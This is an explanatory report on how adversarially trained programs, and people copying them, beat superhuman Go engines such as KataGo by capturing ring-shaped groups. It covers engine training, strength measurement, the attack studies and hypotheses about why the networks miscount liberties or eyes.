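# How superhuman game engines can lack robust human concepts

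## How Go and chess engines learn, and what "superhuman" measures

A game engine is a computer program that chooses moves in a board game. The best engines have been stronger than any human for years. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion in 1997, and AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. KataGo, a free Go engine, also beats top professionals. But an opponent who knows the technique can capture a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones, a loss that an ordinary club player would see coming and prevent.

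### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a 19 by 19 grid (361 points). Stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines, not diagonally, form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the whole group and removes it from the board.

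A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties. A second stone beside it brings the total to six, because each stone loses the point where the other stands and keeps three of its own. Black needs six moves to capture the pair if White never replies. Usually White does reply, often by attacking the surrounding black stones, which starts a race to capture first. Suppose a white group and a black group have three liberties each, none of them shared, and neither can escape. If White moves first, White fills Black's last liberty on the third move and still has one left. If Black had a fourth liberty, Black would win the same race. Beginners learn this count early, and it works for a group of any shape.

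A group can also become permanently safe from capture. An eye is an empty point that a group completely encloses. An attacker can capture a group with one eye by filling all its outside liberties and then playing in the eye, its last liberty. This fails against a group with two eyes, because a stone played in either eye would have no liberties and capture nothing, and most rule sets forbid such a move. Go players call a group with two eyes "alive" and a group that cannot avoid capture "dead".

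A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. AlphaZero and KataGo, the two engines this report discusses most, learned Go under versions of the Tromp-Taylor rules. Under these rules, players score one point for each of their stones and one for each empty point that only their stones surround (territory). White also receives a bonus, typically 7.5 points, for moving second. The ko rule forbids immediately retaking a single stone if that would restore the previous position, and superko forbids restoring any earlier position in the game.

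### How AlphaZero learns

Older chess engines relied on knowledge that people wrote in by hand, such as the worth of a bishop or the safety of a king, and on a very fast search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described DeepMind's AlphaZero, which replaced the handwritten knowledge with learning. The program is given only the rules of a game, starts by playing at random, and improves by playing itself. The same method worked for chess, Go and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess.

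At the centre sits a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, written θ. Its input for Go is a stack of 17 grids, which record where each side's stones stood in the last eight positions and whose turn it is. Nothing in the input marks a group, a liberty or an eye. For a position *s* the network produces two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The policy output **p** assigns a probability to each possible move, with high probabilities for moves that look good. The value output *v* estimates the result as a number between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win).

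Tree search then improves on these first guesses. The search grows a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each pass starts from the current position and walks down the tree, and at every step it takes the move *m* with the highest score. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the score in the form that KataGo uses:

$$\text{score}_m = V_m + 1.1 \times p_m \times \frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_m}$$

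*V*<sub>m</sub> is the average value of the positions the search has examined after move *m*, *p*<sub>m</sub> is the move's policy probability, *n*<sub>m</sub> is the number of times the search has tried it, and *n* is the sum of those counts over all the moves available there. The second half of the formula is a bonus for moves that the policy favours but the search has rarely tried. When the pass reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result updates the averages for the moves that led there. The number of positions the engine examines before it plays is called the number of visits, and in a match it normally plays the move it has tried most often.

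The policy output strongly affects how soon a search returns to a move. Suppose that after 100 visits, move A has a probability of 0.4, 60 visits and an average value of 0.10, which gives it a score of 0.17. Move B has had one visit, with an average value of 0.05. If the policy gave B a probability of 0.03, its score is about 0.22 and the search tries it again next. If the policy gave B only 0.001, its score is 0.06, and if the search keeps returning to A, roughly 10,000 visits pass before it tries B again. Even a deep search can therefore miss the only move that saves the game because the policy network gave that move too low a probability.

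Silver and colleagues argue that search should smooth out the network's mistakes because it averages over many evaluations, so errors tend to cancel. This works when the errors point in different directions, but if the network misjudges one kind of group in the same way every time, the average is wrong too.

Training runs as a loop. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game, with 800 simulations (passes down the tree) for each move, and picks moves in proportion to their visit counts. Some random noise in the probabilities at the top of the tree makes it try moves that it would otherwise ignore. The finished game has a result *z*: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Each position from the game becomes a training example, along with its visit proportions **π** and the final result, and the program adjusts θ to reduce the loss, a measure of error:

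$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The squared term is small when the value output is close to the actual result. If the network rates a position +0.8 and the game ends in defeat, the term is (−1.8)² = 3.24; a rating of −0.8 would have given 0.04. The middle term is smaller when the policy output puts high probability on the moves the search visited most. The last term, with a small constant *c*, keeps the parameters small, which makes the network less likely to memorise accidents of particular games.

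The adjusted network then plays the next games. Search usually finds better moves than the network's policy output alone, so each round trains the network to produce, without search, the moves it had just needed 800 simulations to find. For Go, DeepMind ran this loop for 34 hours, generating 21 million games on 5,000 specialised chips.

The loss has no term for whether a group is alive or how many liberties it has. Getting these right lowers the loss only so far as it helps the network predict results and search choices in the positions that self-play produces. What the network learns is also specific to its game. DeepMind used the same general method for all three games but trained a separate network for each, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

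### What KataGo adds

David Wu, then at the trading firm Jane Street, built KataGo to get the same result with far less computation. It keeps AlphaZero's training loop and starts from random play. Wu's main run took 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors and surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation.

KataGo needed less computation partly because its network trained on extra prediction targets. AlphaZero's value output learns only from whether each Go game was won or lost, which doesn't show where on the board things went wrong. KataGo's network must also predict the final score and who will own each point at the end of the game. If it expected to keep a corner that it lost, the training error is tied to that corner. It also predicts the opponent's next move, but this prediction is used only for training, not for choosing moves.

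KataGo's input is richer as well. Wu wrote code that marks every stone whose group has exactly one, two or three liberties. It also marks areas that are safe even if their owner passes forever, and stones that an opponent can capture in a ladder, a forced zigzag chase that is one of the first tactics beginners learn. Groups with four or more liberties get no liberty mark, so the network has to infer their condition from the stones.

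Wu tested these additions by removing one kind at a time in shorter training runs of about two days. Reaching the same strength took about 1.65 times as long without the ownership and score targets, and about 1.55 times as long without the handmade inputs and two small endgame shortcuts. With these additions, KataGo has more help with capture and territory than AlphaZero had, which makes its trouble with rings harder to attribute to a simple lack of information.

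### Measuring strength

The simplest measure is the share of games won against a given opponent. Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players, turn such shares into a scale. If player A has rating *R*<sub>A</sub> and player B has *R*<sub>B</sub>, the score that the formula predicts for A, with a draw as half a win, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

An Elo lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64%, and a lead of 400 predicts about 91%. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none in its 100-game match against Stockfish, the champion chess program of the day. Counting each draw as half a win, it scored 64%, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 points. It won 60 games to 40 against an earlier version of DeepMind's Go program, a lead of about 70 points.

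An Elo rating is valid only within the pool of players who produced it. Because the formula gives each player a single number, it implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A is the favourite against C. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs that beat KataGo but lose to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. Elo ratings cannot represent all three of these results at once.

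"Superhuman" means stronger than the best humans in ordinary play, as measured by match results or ratings. In Go, ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. KataGo then won 239 of 400 games against ELF at equal search, which is indirect evidence that it is superhuman too. Whether an engine is superhuman also depends on how much it searches. Wang and colleagues estimate that the strongest KataGo network of their time plays at about the level of a top-100 European player without search, and is much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits a move. At ten million visits, the margin is larger still.

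Go players also measure differences in strength by handicap, a method older than Elo. The weaker player takes Black and starts with extra stones on the board, and the number of stones needed to make the games even measures the gap. A program that aims only at winning has little basis for choosing between moves when it starts far behind, since nearly all of them look lost. KataGo also aims for a better score, and Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* credits this for its strong play in handicap games, where other AlphaZero-style programs did badly.

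In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the top-ranked human player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap. *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, reports that KataGo ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards and had 20 seconds a move. Shin had five hours, then 30 seconds a move, and KataGo could not compute while he was thinking. In training Shin had never beaten KataGo with two stones, only with three.

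Shin lost the first game on 17 July. Shin had not prepared for KataGo's third move, and a small mistake at move 90 let KataGo take over the middle of the board. Shin won the second game by 4.5 points on 19 July. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reports that this made Shin the first player to beat KataGo in an official game. Shin won the deciding game on 21 July by 11.5 points.

Both of Shin's wins came from ordinary play rather than a known flaw in the engine. His two-stone handicap was worth about 17 points at the start, and he planned to hold on to that lead. In the second game, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin chose a long opening sequence that settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up, then counted the endgame accurately. The deciding game was a quiet contest over territory with one well-timed attack from move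 80, according to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), an article on the Shanghai news site 观察者网 that drew on the Korean agency Yonhap.

That account puts Shin's winning chances at the start of the decider at 99%. The engine's percentage may not reflect his real chances against KataGo, because self-play trains the value output to predict games between equals, and Shin had lost the first game from the same handicap. Three games are also too few to measure the gap precisely, since a player with a 30% chance in each game wins at least two out of three about 22% of the time. KataGo would also have searched more on better hardware or with more time per move. Still, the result suggests that at 20 seconds a move the gap between KataGo and the best human is around two stones, which is a wide margin between top players and leaves KataGo superhuman in even games.

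### Concepts and robust concepts

A concept is a property of positions that a player can recognise and act on. For example, a player with the concept "this group can be captured" sees the danger and either saves the group or gives it up for something better. A concept is robust if the player applies it correctly wherever it matters, including in rare or unfamiliar positions. People's concepts aren't always robust either. Club players miscount long capturing races, though they can go back, point at the liberties and count again.

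Ratings and handicaps measure average-case performance, or how well a system does in the situations it usually meets. Robustness concerns worst-case performance, or how well it does in the situations that are hardest for it, including those an opponent seeks out. In Go, it seemed that a system with strong average-case performance should also have strong worst-case performance. Every opponent is trying to win, so a weakness should show up in lost games, and the next round of training should remove it. In theory, an idealised form of self-play also provably converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo as their target partly because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

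## How top Go engines lose ring-shaped groups of stones

Wang and colleagues found a method that beats KataGo at superhuman settings in more than 97% of games. Their program gets KataGo to connect its stones in a large ring, which they call a cyclic group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. They posted their first results in November 2022, added the ring attack in a second version and published the full study in 2023. Researchers have since retrained KataGo against the attack and trained new adversaries to beat the retrained engine.

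### Training an adversary against a frozen engine

An adversary is a program trained only to beat one fixed engine, its victim. The victim was a KataGo network from June 2022, the strongest with a reliable rating at the time. The team froze it, so it couldn't learn from its losses. During a game the adversary could only place stones or pass, but it could also feed any position to a copy of KataGo's network and see the outputs, though not the network's parameters. Anyone who downloads KataGo has at least that much access.

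The adversary's network was much smaller than KataGo's (6 blocks of layers against 40) and started from random parameters. It learned in a loop like AlphaZero's, except that it played KataGo instead of itself and learned only from positions where it was its turn to move. AlphaZero's tree search uses its own policy output to predict the opponent's moves, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy of itself. Wang and colleagues changed the adversary's search to use KataGo's policy output for those moves instead. A bad move can therefore score well in the search if KataGo's network is unlikely to choose the reply that punishes it.

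A random player loses nearly every game against a top engine and learns little, so the team raised the difficulty in 28 stages. The adversary first faced an early, weak KataGo network without search, then stronger networks, then the strongest network with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move. It moved up a stage when it won more than half its games, or three quarters in the later stages.

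The first adversary this method produced won by getting KataGo to pass too early, not by capturing a ring-shaped group. It secured one corner, left a few stray stones in KataGo's far larger area, and passed. KataGo passed as well, which ended the game. KataGo then lost most of its territory under Tromp-Taylor rules, because the empty areas there bordered stones of both colours. This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search, but none once KataGo searched 32 positions a move. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) report in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that some Go players doubted this was a real flaw, because two human players would have agreed that the stray stones were dead and given KataGo the game. However, KataGo had trained under Tromp-Taylor rules, and the team had set it to use them. The team still patched the engine so that it could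 pass only when it had no legal moves left outside its own secure territory, and the first adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

The team ran the training again against the patched engine. One of the researchers recalls in a LessWrong comment on the same article that the team doubted the method could beat the stronger engine and considered cancelling the run. They let it continue because they had idle graphics processors, and a few days later the win rate jumped.

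The team's Go expert, Kellin Pelrine, reviewed sample games from each stage of this run. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was trapping large KataGo groups that had few liberties, surrounding them with ko fights and stones that KataGo could capture immediately. KataGo often lost such a group by filling one of its own last two liberties. This worked against KataGo without search but almost never when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps the adversary relied mostly on rings, and near 500 million it began to beat deep search consistently. By then it had learned to set traps that made the capture unavoidable several moves in advance. The run used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training, and about 1 million games compared with KataGo's 57 million.

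Players had used KataGo as a sparring partner and analysis tool since 2019 without finding a reliable way to beat it. David Wu, KataGo's developer, wrote in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that its weakness with ring-shaped groups first came to light in about 2020 or 2021. But nobody knew that an opponent could exploit it in game after game, and Wang and colleagues heard of the weakness only after they had trained their adversary.

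Such rings are rare in normal play. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong explainer of the attack, Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. A notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years. Self-play therefore gave KataGo few examples to learn from. People trying to play well also had little reason to look for rings, because setting one up means giving the opponent most of the board, which loses if the opponent defends the ring. The adversary's training rewarded only wins against one opponent, which didn't defend the ring.

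### One game, move by move

Pelrine annotated a game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits a move and a slightly earlier version of the adversary played White with 600. The adversary opened poorly. KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10, and a strong human playing Black would also have had a large advantage.

At move 20 White began to build a small group in one quarter of the board as bait. The group was a square four, a type that players would normally consider dead. Elsewhere White played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge and let Black take the centre. Pelrine suspects that this helped later, because KataGo was so strong in the centre that it did not need to answer many of White's moves there.

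At move 74 White started to use the "dead" stones. Over more than a hundred moves, it slowly surrounded Black's stones in the top left, and Black's group there grew into a closed loop with white stones inside and outside it. Such a group can live only in the ordinary ways, by making two eyes, capturing some of the stones around it, or connecting to a safe group elsewhere. Otherwise it is in a race like the ones described earlier, and that race includes the inner white stones. They look dead, but Black can't simply remove them to gain space while they still have liberties.

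Black could have saved the ring at any time before White's move 189 and would then have won by a huge margin. Pelrine marks one spot where a single black stone would have been enough at that stage. KataGo played elsewhere, and after move 189 the ring could not be saved. The game lasted another 109 moves because the patched engine could not pass, and White won by 83.5 points, according to the project's website, FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*.

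KataGo's value output gave almost no warning in games like this one. For most of a lost game, it typically put KataGo's chance of winning above 99%, and it often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. In some games it swung back and forth first. In one of them, the estimate was 91% at move 248, and the adversary captured the ring at move 273. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident.

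### Win rates and the effect of deeper search

The fully trained adversary used 600 visits per move in all the matches below. Wang and colleagues tested it against both the patched KataGo it had trained on and the ordinary version, to check that the patch wasn't causing the losses.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | patched | 1,048 | 100% |
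| No search | ordinary | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | ordinary | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | ordinary | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | ordinary | 50 | 72% |

The first four results are precise. The last two come from 50 games each, so the true figure at ten million visits could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, and the drop from 82% to 72% could be chance. Even about 58% would be remarkable against an engine searching that deeply, since ten million visits take more than an hour a move on high-end consumer hardware.

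The adversary tended to win or lose by a wide margin, because it either captured the ring or had given up most of the board without gaining anything in return. In the sample that FAR AI shows from the ten-million-visit match, it won by between 89.5 and 167.5 points and lost by 127.5 and 282.5. It built rings and won games only on boards of at least 12 by 12.

The adversary won less often when KataGo searched more, but that doesn't prove that KataGo evaluates rings better. KataGo might just build fewer of them. The adversary also predicts KataGo's replies from the policy output, so it underestimates KataGo's play when KataGo searches more. To separate these effects, Pelrine picked ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. The team then gave KataGo more visits in those positions and checked whether its first choice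 was a winning move.

| Visits | Positions (of 10) with a winning first choice |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 |
| 250,000 | 7 |
| 500,000 | 8 |

So search helps with the judgement itself, at least in traps built for a low-search opponent. The ten games came from an older adversary that had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. With further training, the adversary built deeper traps. Pelrine compared 25 of its wins over a low-search KataGo with 25 over KataGo at ten million visits, and counted the moves between KataGo's last chance and the fastest possible capture. The average was 6.4 moves in the low-search games and 8.4 in the others. In six of the low-search games the gap was only three moves, and KataGo solved five of those six positions at 500,000 visits and the sixth at 2.5 million.

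The hardest test gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost at a million visits a move. That is around a hundred times as many visits as in a typical match between computers, yet KataGo still chose a losing move in all five. Five positions are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they do show that no practical amount of extra search will reliably prevent these mistakes.

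Low move probabilities can keep the search from finding a single good move, and they do more harm here because KataGo must follow the whole sequence in which White fills the liberties. When its network rates the ring as safe, it gives those moves low probabilities. If the line needs four such moves and the search gives each one 1% of the visits at its turn, only one visit in a hundred million reaches the end, even before counting Black's moves in between.

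Wu describes a similar problem in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, a thread on the Online Go Server forum. He explains that a few visits to the right move are enough to show that it is good if the network has learned to judge the simpler ring positions, but ten million visits might not be enough if the network also misjudges the positions several moves later.

The 72% and 82% win rates may also understate the problem. In five of the nine games that the adversary lost against KataGo at a million visits, it had a winning position and then made a mistake. In all five, it found the correct move when its search simulated KataGo's search and not only KataGo's policy output, though one position needed 100,000 simulated visits. With better predictions of KataGo's moves, the adversary would probably have won some of those games.

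### People who repeat the attack by hand

A person can learn the method from game records. Pelrine, a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. On the KGS server he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program that was the strongest bot available there at the time. FAR AI's *Human games* reports that he captured the ring in the fifteenth game too, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat KataGo at 100,000 visits a move.

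Pelrine places a group where KataGo is likely to surround it, surrounds the surrounding stones, and makes their capture certain before KataGo defends them. Meanwhile, he has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. In his win over KataGo at 100,000 visits, the inner group was in place by move 36. By move 95, KataGo's best move was to complete the ring around it. Pelrine had closed the outer circle by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210. KataGo was therefore right to complete the ring, but it later failed to protect it.

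Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 head starts of three, five and nine stones, and won each time. A professional with nine extra stones would beat any opponent practically every time. Shin Jin-seo needed two extra stones to win his match by ordinary means. Pelrine played an older bot, and the two results measure different things, but they show how much the ring helps a player who knows about it. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's encirclement had many gaps at move 141, and the bot could easily have made its surrounded group safe or captured key white stones. It did neither, and resigned at move 227.

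Members of the Online Go forum soon worked out the method from the published games and summed it up as surrounding KataGo's circular group from outside and inside. One of them captured a large group but still lost, because they were too far behind on the rest of the board. Another reported a win against a KataGo bot at 50 playouts a move. Wang and colleagues put the start of superhuman strength at roughly 128 playouts, so this win shows that amateurs could copy the method, but not that they could beat a superhuman engine with it. The forum post *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023) describes a video in which the Go teacher Nick Sibicky also used the exploit against a strong program.

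In August 2026 Ke Jie, the Chinese champion whom AlphaGo had beaten, said in a livestream that people can now beat the strongest Go programs by "playing dumb". According to *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a column by the media account 三言财经 on the Chinese portal 凤凰网, Ke said that researchers first used a very weak program to beat a strong one, and people then found they could do the same. They play chaotic moves, the program follows along, and it slowly collapses, even with a nine-stone head start. Ke was sure he would have beaten AlphaGo if he had known this. The column doesn't mention rings or cite any particular game, but his description closely matches the work of Wang and colleagues. His account shows that a top professional takes the weakness seriously, but it adds no new evidence about how often the method works.

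### Do other engines share the weakness?

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary, without further training, against ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, another free engine built on the AlphaZero method. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero at up to 40,000 visits a move and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF at 80,000. These rates are much lower than the 97% against KataGo, and some readers concluded that the flaw was mainly KataGo's.

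But the adversary loses to amateurs, so any wins against engines this strong need explaining. Tony Wang, the study's first author, calculated in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that a human who won 3.5% of games against the world's top player would rank among the best 250 in the world. The adversary also won these games by capturing rings, as it had against KataGo.

Wu also tested Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, another independent copy of AlphaZero's method, on single ring positions and found that all of them misjudged the rings as badly as KataGo. He didn't publish a count, so these spot checks by a developer don't give an error rate. Tony Wang pointed to a video in which FineArt and Golaxy, two strong Chinese engines, misjudge similar positions, though his team had not confirmed this.

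The adversary can have low win rates against engines that share the misjudgement, because an attack also needs the game to reach a position that exposes it. An experienced Go player commenting on the LessWrong copy of the article by Gleave and colleagues explains that different engines choose differently among moves that look about equally good to them. The adversary had memorised how KataGo tends to play during the long build-up, and another engine may spoil the trap by chance, without detecting any danger. The adversary often blundered several times even after reaching a winning position, since KataGo rarely took advantage.

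Most human attackers are less reliable than the adversary at setting up the ring, but once they have a winning position they tend to close off the opponent's chances. This player thinks such habits carry over better from one engine to another. Pelrine's results fit this explanation. Playing by hand, he won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits and also beat it at 100,000, where the adversary had won about one game in 16. Other people have used the ring attack to beat the engines ELF, FineArt and Sai. FAR AI later built an engine on a transformer, a different network design from the one these engines share, and found that it also loses to the ring attack.

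It is less clear whether the one published attack on AlphaZero itself exploited the ring weakness. At about the same time as Wang and colleagues, a DeepMind team trained an adversary that won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that AlphaZero with 800 visits plays at a level between a top-300 professional and slightly superhuman. One of the Go researchers thinks the DeepMind team found a different exploit, because the only final position shown in an early version of its paper doesn't look like the result of capturing a large ring.

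### Would a novice have saved the ring?

Descriptions of the attack often claim that a beginner would not have lost these groups. This claim rests partly on Pelrine's expert judgement. In the annotated game, he calls the saving moves trivial for any human who plays at KataGo's usual level, and says that someone who had played for only a few months might find them. Nobody tested whether such a player would.

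The rest of the evidence comes from people beating the adversary. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a Go novice, played it twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team then let the public play it on the Go server KGS for a month. Over more than 2,300 games, it earned a novice rank of around 17 kyu (kyu ranks count down as a player improves). Adam Gleave, another of the researchers, said of the adversaries in Scientific American that "we've beaten them ourselves fairly easily". The adversary was at a disadvantage against people because it predicted their moves with KataGo's policy output. The team doubts that this mattered much, because the adversary did badly even against other versions of KataGo.

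These games show that the adversary is weak at Go in general, but a novice can beat a weak player without facing a hard decision about a ring. A direct test would give novices the positions where KataGo had its last chance to save the ring and count how many find a saving move. Neither Wang and colleagues nor the players who copied the attack report doing this. The result would probably depend on the position. When the capture is three moves away, a beginner who counts liberties has a good chance of seeing it. The traps that beat KataGo at ten million visits were harder. The last chance came more than eight moves before the capture on average, and there were more plausible moves to choose from, so a novice could easily go wrong. The claim is more likely to be true of a competent club player, who would see early that the ring had no eyes and, when far ahead, would use a move to make it safe.

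## Why networks misjudge rings, and why repairs have not held

David Wu thinks that KataGo's network counts some liberties or eyes more than once when a group closes into a ring, because of how the network moves information across the board. He proposed this in 2023 in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, and gave it more than a 70% chance of being broadly right.

### Counting round a loop

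The KataGo networks of that time were convolutional. Each layer of such a network computes new numbers for every point on the board from the previous layer's numbers at that point and the eight points around it. Information therefore travels one point per layer and takes many layers to get from one end of a long group to the other. KataGo also computes some board-wide summaries, but these don't show which stones belong to the same group.

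Under these limits, training could easily produce a simple method for counting liberties. At each stone, the network takes a running count from the neighbour on one side, adds the liberties next to that stone, and passes the sum to the neighbour on the other side. A second count runs the opposite way. The counts from every direction add up to the group's total. This works well for any group that has ends, however much it branches. Wu, posting as lightvector in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, compares the method to walking along the group in every direction and counting until the group stops. On a large ring the walk never stops, so the count keeps growing.

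A small example illustrates the idea. It is not a reading of what KataGo's network actually computes. Sixteen black stones form a loop around the edge of a 5 by 5 square, numbered 1 to 16 clockwise. The ring has two liberties, one beside stone 1 and one beside stone 9, and white stones fill every other point next to it. Let *ℓ*<sub>i</sub> be the number of liberties beside stone *i*, so that *ℓ*<sub>1</sub> and *ℓ*<sub>9</sub> are 1 and the rest are 0. After *t* layers, the clockwise count *a* and the anticlockwise count *b* arriving at stone *i* are

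$$a_i(t) = \ell_{i-1} + a_{i-1}(t-1), \qquad b_i(t) = \ell_{i+1} + b_{i+1}(t-1)$$

Both counts start at zero, and stone 16 sits next to stone 1. Stone *i*'s estimate for the whole group is *ℓ*<sub>i</sub> + *a*<sub>i</sub> + *b*<sub>i</sub>. Stone 5 is halfway between the two liberties, four steps from each by the shorter route and twelve by the longer. The table also shows stone 5's estimate if a white stone replaces stone 13, which cuts the loop but leaves the group with the same two liberties.

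| Layers | Estimate at stone 5, closed ring | Estimate at stone 5, ring cut at stone 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 |
| 20 | 6 | 2 |
| 28 | 8 | 2 |

After four layers the estimate is correct. By the twelfth layer each liberty has reached stone 5 by both paths, so the estimate is four liberties. Each further lap around the ring increases the estimate.

A conventional program gets the right answer with a flood fill:

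1. Mark one stone of the group and put it on a list.
2. For each stone on the list, look at its four neighbours. Mark any unmarked stone of the same colour and add it to the list. Write down the position of any empty point, unless it is already written down.
3. When no stones are left to check, count the empty points.

The search starts at stone 1, spreads both ways round the ring and meets at stone 9. The stones there are already marked, so the search ends with two liberties recorded. The flood fill works because it records which stones it has visited and which liberties it has found. A running count is a single number with no such record. Wu points out that a network would need to attach this information to its counts, which takes more of its capacity and is harder to learn. The simple method he describes gives the right answer in nearly every natural game, so training puts little pressure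 on the network to replace it.

Networks have no trouble with small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye. A few layers are enough to cover the whole shape, and such rings are very common in the training games.

### What KataGo's liberty marks leave out

The liberty marks that Wu's code adds to KataGo's input would give the network the correct liberty count for the ring in the example. This is a problem for the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which the network just miscounts the liberties.

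However, the marks cover only part of what a player needs to know. They stop at three liberties, but the traps that beat KataGo close several moves before the capture, when the ring may still have more than three. They also describe the current board, not the board five moves later. A fight depends on how many moves the attacker needs to capture, which can differ from the number of empty points. Wu gives the example of a group with two liberties, one of them its eye. If the attacker can't safely play on the other without first making a connecting move, the capture takes three moves. Strong players count these "fighting liberties", and Wu expects a network to learn something closer to them than to the literal number of liberties.

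KataGo has no input that marks eyes, and Wu thinks the network is more likely to be miscounting eyes than liberties. A group with two or more eyes is safe whatever surrounds it, so a network that counts the ring's only eye twice will treat a doomed group as completely safe. The inputs that mark liberties wouldn't correct this, because a living group can have as few as two liberties. Overcounting liberties would have a less predictable effect, since the number a group needs depends on its neighbours. Double-counted eyes would also fit the value output's high confidence until shortly before many of the captures.

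Some rings are safer than they look, which makes the correct rule harder to learn. A false eye looks like an eye, but the attacker can usually cut off some of the stones around it and force the defender to fill the eye. If those stones also connect to the rest of the group around the other side of a ring, the cut fails, and two false eyes can keep the group alive. Go players call this shape a two-headed dragon. A network that judges every large ring to be alive will sometimes be right, but for the wrong reason.

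Leela Zero, whose inputs don't mark liberties, has the same kind of trouble. Users had found positions in which it failed to detect that a large group was one move from capture. Wu takes this as evidence that such networks learn a collection of shortcuts that nearly always work, rather than a general method for counting.

### Testing the explanation with matched positions

To test whether the closed loop was the cause, Wu edited positions that KataGo misjudged. When he broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, so that the fight stayed much the same, the misjudgement went away. With the ring intact, it appeared whether most of the ring's liberties lay outside the ring or between the ring and the inner group. KataGo handled other groups with interior liberties well as long as no large loop was present, which counts against the suggestion that interior liberties were the real problem.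 Wu, KataGo's developer, checked a range of positions but did not publish a count.

Wang and colleagues looked for the difference inside the network by comparing its activations (the numbers its layers compute) on minimal pairs of boards, in which a small edit breaks the ring but leaves the state of the game unchanged. Because any edit changes some activations, they also included a control pair. The activations diverged from about layer 21, and at layer 26 the team singled out two channels (a channel is one of the many values a layer keeps for each point on the board).

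The late divergence fits Wu's account. In the 16-stone example, the closed ring and the cut ring give stone 5 the same count until enough layers have passed for a signal to travel the long way around the ring. But many other computations also need many layers, so the timing is weak evidence for Wu's account. The study narrows down where the network starts to treat a ring differently, but a difference in activations isn't enough to determine whether the two channels carry a count of eyes, a count of liberties or something else, or to explain why training produced them.

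### Rarity and search depth

Wu's explanation includes the rarity of rings in self-play, and KataGo's later training suggests that this rarity matters. In December 2022 the project began starting a small share of its self-play games from positions that already contained rings. Within two months Wu saw large changes in the network's judgement of many such positions, with no sign that the improvement had levelled off. In one position that players tracked, the policy probability of the correct move rose from 2% to 7.8% over three successive networks.

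In the earlier example of a line that needs four good moves, a rise from 2% to 7.8% a move increases the share of search visits that reach the end from about one in six million to about one in 27,000.

Search depth alone explains less. If KataGo erred only because the capture lay too many moves ahead, it should misjudge a broken ring about as often as a closed one, since the capture is just as far away. Wu's edited positions suggest that it doesn't. The network's value output is also wrong before any search begins, so the error doesn't come from the search, although deeper search can make up for it in some positions, as the tests at up to 500,000 visits showed.

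### Training on ring positions

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether three kinds of repair make a Go engine robust. Several of them had worked on the original attack, and they used its method to train new adversaries, always with 600 visits a move. They usually started from an existing adversary instead of a random network.

Researchers judged the engines by three standards. An engine is human-robust if an ordinarily skilled player who took over at any point in its games, without hindsight, would not consistently get a much better result. The other two standards are how much computation an attacker needs to find a winning strategy and how quickly extra search makes the engine safer. A repair can do well on one standard and badly on another.

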